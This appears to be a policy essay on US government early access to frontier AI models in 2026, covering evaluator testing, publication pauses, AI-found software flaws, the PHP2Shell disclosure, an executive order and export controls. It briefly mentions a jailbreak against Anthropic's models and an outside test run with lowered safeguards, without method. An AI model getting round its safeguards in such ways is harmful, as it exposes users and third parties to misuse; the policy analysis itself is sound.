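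| Publication | None expected | Up to the evaluator and its government | A list of models; most documentation stays confidential |
| Power to act | None comes with the briefing | None comes with the agreement | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and impose fines |
| Cost to the lab | A few meetings and some risk of leaks | Staff time, possible delay and the risk of letting out a model without safeguards | Lasting paperwork, required tests and legal liability |

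In principle, testing gives officials much better information than a briefing, but they may not make more use of it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and the results appear to have had little influence on the decision. The controls followed a report from Amazon's researchers, and cabinet members and White House staff fought over what to do. A company with access to the right people can evidently influence the government more than the government's own testers can. Transformer notes that no one in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

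AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it is better connected, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. It also has much more money than CAISI, almost six times as much by Transformer's estimate and about eight times by the Associated Press's. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI's annual $10 million. With more than three times CAISI's staff, AISI can look for more problems, and its results reach the public more often. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

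When access is voluntary, an evaluator may also lose some of it after a test goes badly. After the July incident, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review is reasonable, since AISI's experiment had put strangers on the internet at risk. But a lab embarrassed by a finding could use the same process to give testers less access next time, and a voluntary agreement would not prevent that. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, and it said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation.

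### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Trump administration made CAISI's testing much more like a private briefing. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the president's new executive order. CAISI would keep evaluating models and sharing its findings within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources and linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A month earlier, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

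Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the Journal had named as one of the officials behind the pause. Budd supported a role for the NSA, which the executive order had put in charge of deciding which models pass a classified benchmark. But he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and testing organisations, and that CAISI's reports on security holes in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

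There are good reasons to leave out dangerous details or wait until a model's release to publish test results, as the American and British institutes did in 2024. A report that describes exactly how a model got into a network could help criminals, and a detailed score for an unreleased model shows foreign rivals how far ahead an American lab is. These reasons don't easily justify withholding the overall result for a model whose developer has already published hundreds of pages about it. If that result is withheld, the company that sells the model is the public's only source for claims that it is powerful and that its safeguards work.

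Unpublished tests still help government officials, who no longer have to rely on the lab's claims. For a water company or a member of Congress without access to the results, however, a testing agreement differs little from a briefing. In both cases, a lab has shown a model to selected officials, who may or may not act on what they know, and nobody outside can tell whether they decided correctly.

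### What CAISI publishes now

CAISI has continued to publish some research, so the Associated Press's report on 8 November that it had "stopped publishing its research", carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is too broad. The centre's list of publications at NIST includes assessments, released after the reported pause, of three Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The centre has also continued to publish advice about methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.

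Public reporting on individual American models has disappeared. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and AISI produced together, reports that the Chinese model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With their safeguards disabled, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5 on average. The written findings treat those American models as a group, so a hospital can learn that they are better at hacking than Kimi K3 but not which of them it should worry about most.

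CAISI also needs no testing agreement to examine a model that anyone can download or use online, so its reports on Chinese models do not show that the agreements still produce public knowledge. The reports suggest that the government publishes what is useful in its competition with China and keeps what it learns about American companies to itself. A possible, less political explanation is that labs share unreleased models in confidence and CAISI fears losing access if it publishes. But Anthropic and OpenAI accepted publication in 2024, and AISI published its July findings about their models and remained a testing partner.

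Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. The administration had told CAISI to study both in its AI Action Plan. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain the reported block on model assessments and the removal of documents about the testing agreements. Both letters focus on what the public should know about Chinese models. It is easier to argue for that in Congress than for publishing unflattering results about American models, and CAISI's work on Chinese models has mostly continued.

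Some results on American models may still come out through companies that work with CAISI. In October Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, announced in February 2025. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. The finding is useful, but Scale wants to build more such tests for the government, so it is less independent than a public body with no product to sell.

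CAISI's independence has also become less certain. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. If CAISI published the names of the American models it tests and the results, outsiders could judge between these views by comparing its findings with what the labs say about the same models.

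## The argument for warning security agencies first

The best reason to tell a few officials about a new model before everyone else is that they may be able to use the time to protect people. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Some models can cause serious harm soon after release.
2. Advance notice gives defenders time to act.
3. Security agencies can turn that notice into protection.
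4. Telling everyone at once would also warn attackers.

If all of this is true, labs should tell security agencies first. Whether it is true depends a lot on what the lab is telling them. Saying that a model is very good at hacking is different from saying that it found a flaw in a particular line of a particular program.

### What Mythos Preview found

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the announcement of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices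 use, the model built an attack that could forge certificates, which would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

These counts come mostly from the finders themselves. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had better checks, because outside security firms examined a sample of the results. Of 1,752 flaws the model rated high or critical, about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent deserved the rating. The model overestimates how many serious flaws it finds, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

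Bruce Schneier, a well-known security researcher, called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others judge (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). If Schneier is right, the danger predates Mythos, and a warning tied to its release came late. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging that models already on general sale can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

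Finding a software flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, but attackers can do that very quickly. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in WordPress, the website software, about 90 minutes after an emergency patch came out on 17 July 2026. A skilled reader can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old code. It is unclear how much AI helped these attackers, so the case is better evidence of how little time defenders have than of how much a new model helps attackers.

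It is reasonable to believe that a model like Mythos Preview could cause serious harm within days if released without safeguards. This is untested because Anthropic held the model back.

### Seventy-five patches

Advance notice helps only if defenders can do something with it. Anthropic's figures for open-source software show where the work gets stuck:

| Flaws rated high or critical, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
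|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. At the time of the April announcement, less than 1 per cent of all the model's findings had a full patch, according to Mostly Serious. Schneier called the low number of patches "fishy". Anthropic's explanation is that many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers are overloaded. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

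High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure excludes repairs that are still unfinished.

Companies that fix their own code patch flaws faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects usually depending on volunteers, who have to receive a report, understand it and write a patch in their spare time. These volunteers need more help more than they need more notice. Anthropic announced in April that it was committing $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and other participants. In October it began offering maintainers free scanning, according to *Claude Helps Secure Open Source as Anthropic Offers Free Vulnerability Scanning* (Paganini,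 2026). Credits and scans are useful, but scans also add to the number of flaws that somebody has to fix.

The same limit applies inside government. Axios noted in April that many agencies run old systems that are hard to patch. The June executive order lets the government have a model up to 30 days before the lab's other trusted partners. At two weeks per patch, 30 days is long enough for a well-staffed team to fix the worst flaws in its own product, but far too short to clear a backlog of hundreds of flaws.

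This part of the argument also fits hacking much better than other dangers. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, officials would have no patch to install, and new vaccines and larger stockpiles take much longer than a few weeks. Most of the protection would have to come from the model's safeguards or from not releasing it.

### Gold Eagle and the missing results

Security agencies mostly leave patches to software makers, but they can do things that no company can. CISA can issue binding directives that make civilian federal agencies fix their systems. An intelligence service may know which flaws foreign hackers are already using. Officials can also reach hospitals and water companies that would ignore an email from an AI lab.

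The US government's main attempt to turn AI's findings into protection is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, in which companies take part voluntarily. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury secretary to form it in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. It is supposed to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

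The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is worrying because a foreign spy would want to steal a central list of unrepaired flaws.

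The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and prioritising patches, according to CyberScoop, and Inside Privacy adds that it was coordinating "scanning verifications". *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reported on 17 August that CISA and the Treasury had launched software to screen and organise submissions. The software runs within CISA's existing platform for coordinating repairs, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, so at least part of Gold Eagle is an improved way of submitting reports to an existing service.

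The administration does not appear to have published Gold Eagle's results: how many flaws it has received, how many it has helped to fix, or whether the fixes came sooner. Anthropic, by contrast, published its own unflattering patch count within seven weeks of announcing Glasswing.

Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown, but they saw some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first. That seems right. When a single model reports 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, someone has to decide which are most urgent, and a government with good intelligence is well placed to do it. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes competing state and private schemes that have appeared alongside Gold Eagle. A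 researcher with a new flaw now has several places to report it, which could recreate the duplication that Gold Eagle was meant to reduce.

It also matters which agency gets the notice. In April the NSA had the Mythos model, while CISA, which has the widest duty to warn others, had only a briefing on it. It is plausible that agencies can use early notice to provide protection, but there is still little evidence for it.

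### PHP2Shell

The fear that a public warning would help attackers was tested in October 2026. Researchers found two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one flaw occurred when a request used up its memory allowance at a particular instant. This could leave half-finished data on the server, which PHP would later use as if it were complete.

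The researchers reported the weakness to PHP's maintainers privately. Calif, a security company working under an OpenAI programme, sent the first report on 11 August. Wiz, another company, reported it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent further ways of attacking it on 18 September. These dates come from *PHP2Shell* by Moussouris (2026), who has coordinated such disclosures since 2008. Everyone involved accepted an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set date. Close to 100 vendors were preparing fixes under the embargo, according to a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

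The secret began to leak on 16 October, when one of the researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of common software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company found the same flaw that night with its own tools, a frontier model and a basic prompt. Moussouris wrote that giving a hint to skilled people amounts to disclosure.

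On 17 October someone tried the attack on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe hackers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Amazon says it does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked, and PHP brought its release forward by a day. Half an hour later Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake.

Chainguard then published repaired software on the morning of 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc said that other companies had confirmed attacks. The PHP Foundation's board member replied that they had seen only probing, and Barnes agreed that this was no reason to break an embargo, because somebody is always probing. Amazon recorded several attempts in the hours before the release but could not tell whether any would have worked on a real system.

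The patches came out that afternoon. Many site owners were cautious. According to Dowling's *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026), the British government had 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix. By 26 October, a Dutch laboratory's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. Another researcher's decoy servers had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but they were set up to make the attack easy. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no report of mass exploitation at that point.

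Later evidence was a little worse. Tsai also quotes a company called Dream Research, which found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw. The 25 servers are a tiny fraction of the millions that run PHP.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks the embargo worked because the largest web hosts could install fixes before the details were public, but also that everyone got lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. According to one explanation that Tsai relays, an attack has to reach the same "slot" on a server, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the same leaks might have led to a very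 different outcome.

Even so, publishing the first report in August would have left most of the web exposed for ten weeks with no patch. There is a strong case for sharing the details of an unpatched flaw with a few people first.

The case for warning security agencies first is much weaker when the news is that a powerful model exists. Attackers who read in April that Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems still had neither the model nor a list of the flaws. Anthropic could announce the model's abilities publicly because it withheld both. Defenders such as water companies could act on the announcement without a secret briefing, because Anthropic's advice was to install patches faster, require a second proof of identity at login and keep full logs.

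Chainguard needed only a hint, but that hint named the product to search, and Chainguard already had a model able to search it. A public warning that "a new model finds flaws in every major browser" hardly narrows the search compared with a hint that "there is something wrong in PHP." The warning could still push criminals to try harder with the models they have, but that harm is probably small compared with leaving most defenders uninformed.

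### Secrecy with a deadline

The researchers who found the PHP flaws followed a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and both sides keep it secret while the fix is being made. By convention, the finder publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this rule for the flaws that Mythos finds. PHP's maintainers fixed the flaws 71 days after the first report.

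The secrecy can also end early. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reported that when PHP announced its coming release on 20 October, it reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked or attacks began. Chainguard and the PHP Foundation argued over whether attacks had begun. Outsiders can't say whether the Mythos briefings had any such rule for ending the secrecy early.

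Deadlines exist because people who can keep a problem quiet often don't fix it, as happened with PHP. According to Whittaker, researchers had found related bugs in 2024 that stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them then. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem all that time. The PHP Foundation blamed a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus, which delayed work on one flaw for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). A deadline would have forced someone to decide whether the bug could wait, though it would not have produced more specialists. In 2024 they might well have decided that it could wait, but by 2026 AI had helped researchers turn a harmless-looking bug into a way to take over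 a server.

Coordinated disclosure also gives a reason to tell few people, since each extra party makes a leak more likely, as Moussouris stresses. In 2008, a security company accidentally published the details of a flaw in the internet's address system 13 days after the patches shipped, although the finder had begged researchers to keep quiet. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* warns that defenders can also reveal a flaw by installing a protective measure too early. So anyone told early should be able to help enough to justify the risk, for example by writing the patch or getting it installed on many machines.

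Early notice to a security agency only partly meets these conditions. The agency usually cannot fix the flaw, because the code belongs to somebody else. The June order limits the government's head start over other partners, but it sets no deadline for an agency to tell a software maker about a flaw it finds with the model. Early notice could even slow repairs. If a lab gives a model to the government 30 days before giving it to the companies that write browsers and operating systems, those companies lose 30 days of searching unless the agencies pass on what they find.

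The comparison is imperfect because a flaw disappears once everyone has installed the patch, while a model's ability to hack remains, so it isn't obvious when a warning about it is no longer needed. A lab could still set a date in advance for publishing the general warning, and treat each flaw found with the model under the usual 90-day rule.

### Which agencies, for how long, and for what

The need for lead time is a good reason to give a short period of private notice to people who will use it to repair or defend something. Software makers should come first. CISA and its counterparts abroad should also get notice if they pass warnings on quickly, as should regulators of banks or power grids when their own sectors are exposed.

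The argument is harder to apply to intelligence agencies. The NSA has a defensive mission, excellent hackers and a better view of foreign attackers than any company, so a lab that wants help checking a dangerous model would be foolish to ignore it. But the NSA also spies, and American agencies keep some software flaws secret for their own use, so a warning given to the NSA may never reach the software's maker. The argument therefore supports telling the NSA's defenders at the same time as the maker, but not earlier, because the maker needs the advance notice more.

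The argument for warning security agencies first does not support secrecy without an end date. The reason for keeping a flaw secret mostly disappears once users have had time to patch it, or sooner if attackers already know about it. Officials sometimes have grounds to keep a method secret for longer, for instance when old equipment cannot be patched. They then need to explain why that particular detail is still dangerous, and most of what they learned in a briefing will not qualify for longer secrecy.

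Using the model for anything other than defence needs a separate argument. Under the June order, the government's access comes with requirements on "use", but the order does not list the permitted uses. It mentions protecting critical infrastructure when describing the trusted partners' access, but not when describing the government's. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that, by July, the administration was deciding which companies could join Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, although the White House called participation voluntary. There may be a case for letting officials choose a model's users, or for letting spies use it against foreign networks, but a hospital's need for three weeks to patch its servers does not justify either.

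## When early access turns into permission to release

Officials who hear about a model early do not necessarily have any power over it. A lab may inform them of its plans and carry on, or it may consult them, listening to their objections and then making its own decision. Officials have more power if they can delay a release, and the most if they can forbid it for as long as they object.

In 2026 the leading labs informed and consulted the US government about their strongest models. The government delayed one major release and forced two other models off the market for almost three weeks. It did this shortly after the president signed an order disclaiming any plan to license AI models.

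### Section 3 of the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a scheme for the most capable models, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department.

Officials had to build a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the Federal Register, the NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share these assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may learn that its model qualifies without learning exactly why. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre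 at finding software flaws would fall outside the scheme.

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a lab can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The lab and the government then "collaborate" to choose those partners.

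Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, although many news reports describe them as a wait before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the total delay can be longer.

Section 3 does not assign anyone to decide whether a model may go on sale. The NSA director's finding is about what the model can do, and the order leaves open what happens if officials dislike what they see during the 30 days. The section's last clause states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

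That clause protects labs less than it seems to. It limits only section 3, and a later provision preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab that thought officials were running a licensing scheme could not sue them for breaking the order itself. The president gave up little by including the clause because, as the law and policy journal Just Security argued, he could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without a statute authorizing it.

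An earlier draft, which the White House pulled on 21 May, apparently went further. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it included a mandatory 90-day review before release. I would not rely on that description alone, but it is consistent with Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which reports that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be delayed the order for weeks.

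### A calendar for an imaginary model

Suppose a lab wants to release a model in the spring of 2027 and follows the order exactly. Officials use the full 30 days, and the partners have exclusive access to the model for two weeks.

| Date | What happens | Who knows what the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The lab's tests show that the model is very good at hacking | The lab's staff |
| 8 February | The lab asks whether the model is covered | A few officials, from the lab's account |
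| 22 February | The NSA director decides that it is | The same officials and those whom the director consulted |
| 1 March | The lab gives the government access | Officials with access, from their own tests |
| 31 March | Trusted partners get the model | The partners too, within the limits of their contracts |
| 14 April | General release | Anyone who uses the model or reads the lab's report |

The government can use this model 30 days before any partner and 44 days before the public. Under the 90-day draft, with the same starting date, the public would have waited until 13 June. A lab can announce a model's abilities earlier, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but the order doesn't require this, and it doesn't include Congress in the schedule.

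The 30 days are also the only limit on the delay before release. The order sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision and no maximum length for the partner phase. An official who wanted to hold a model back could do so without forbidding its release, by taking longer over the designation or by repeatedly objecting to proposed partners. The order allows the lab to stop cooperating and release the model anyway. How much this helps the lab depends on how the government responds.

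### The export controls of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

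The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This time it said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

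The legal basis was new in several ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had long not treated remote use of software on someone else's servers as an export, and had published three advisory opinions on the point between 2009 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. The rule on military intelligence is also tied to particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown nevertheless accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

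*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' conflicting accounts of what happened before the letter. Amazon had reportedly shown officials the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

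Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side on the technical question. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government's own testers at CAISI may have agreed, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had banned the product. Anthropic says CAISI researchers examined both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but CAISI is not known to have confirmed this publicly.

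The government ended the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a letter. One of his reasons, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, was that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases". Fable 5, the safer version, stayed offline for several more days. This sequence makes sense if officials cared most about knowing exactly who the users were.

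On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick said the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

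Anthropic also added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding work more often. It promised designated officials "expanded early access" to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's evaluators. Officials had already had early access for nearly two years, so only part of the promise was new. But Anthropic made it while under a threat from the department over its products, and when a lab is under such a threat, showing officials a model is no longer just a courtesy.

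### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. In the week of 22 June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit the release to a small group of partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

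A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The June order contains no such step, and the framework it called for did not yet exist.

OpenAI launched the model on 26 June for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing so strict. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Requiring approval for each company gives the government much more control than consulting it by sharing a list of names. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

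CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. The talks involved Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Altman called them a "collaborative back and forth".

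A White House official rejected this description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, since officials may have told OpenAI that they had no further objections, and OpenAI may have taken this as the permission it was waiting for. But OpenAI had said publicly that it did not want a restricted launch, and it held one anyway because the government asked.

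The 13-day delay to general release was short, and OpenAI may have used some of it well. The changes Altman mentioned are harder to judge. The public probably benefited if they were repairs to safeguards, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether officials wanted something else.

### Who chooses the partners

Officials seem to have gained more say over the choice of early users than over any other part of a release. In the spring they had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview. By late June they were approving the names of early users for both leading labs. In July, Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* relayed a CNBC report that future rollouts could require explicit government approval for each partner, with the White House deciding through Gold Eagle.

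This goes beyond the order's wording, which has a lab and the government choose partners together. It is also a strange use of a clearinghouse meant to coordinate repairs. One sensible reason to connect the two is that officials who know which hospitals and utilities are most exposed could send the model there first. But getting a leading model before competitors do is also worth a lot of money to any company.

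### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement.

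The public's information comes from people who attended such meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that the framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models, whose parameters the lab keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit how many employees use it, and log who does. Officials from several offices take part in the review.

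The storage rules and logs are good protections, especially for a model that foreign spies would want to steal. The definition is more worrying, because "state-of-the-art" and "national security risks" could describe almost any new model from a leading lab. The June order at least called for a measured threshold, even if a secret one, and named the person who applies it. When several offices review a model, it is harder to tell who is responsible for a delay. The secret benchmark may make the definition precise, but labs can't plan for a threshold without knowing what it is.

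Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to sell. This is sound testing practice, because results for an unfinished model may not hold for the final one. But the government then gets the model after the lab has finished its work, booked computing power and perhaps told customers to expect it. A week's delay at that stage hurts the lab more than it would have two months earlier, so the lab has more reason to agree to changes that officials request.

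In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". Forlini also mentions a case that looks closer to how the order was designed to work. On 21 July Google said that officials had been able to use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and she reports no official request to restrict it.

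### The October task force and the position in December

On 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the country's spy agencies as director of national intelligence. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

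That is a much wider group than saw the August framework. But consulting a church or a consumer group is different from letting it see a model or the rules for reviewing one. The person in charge also comes from the intelligence side of government. It is unclear whether the task force has any say over individual releases.

As of early December 2026, the June order appears to be the only published text of the scheme. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops labs from sharing them with foreign governments. It may have been published since, but I know of no sign that it has. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are gone, but Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them.

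### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that the United States now has de facto licensing, in which a lab needs official consent to release a model even though no law requires it. He concedes that no single step created such a system but argues that the steps work together. The government sets the standard a model has to meet, influences who gets it early, and has shown that it can take a product off the market. After June, every lab knew what might follow if it refused a request, so officials no longer had to issue orders.

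Conner plainly dislikes the administration, but the same view has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Rozenshtein, who is more careful, thinks the export directive had a plausible legal framework and asks whether the country should have a licensing system at all. He argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to write the standards and the procedure.

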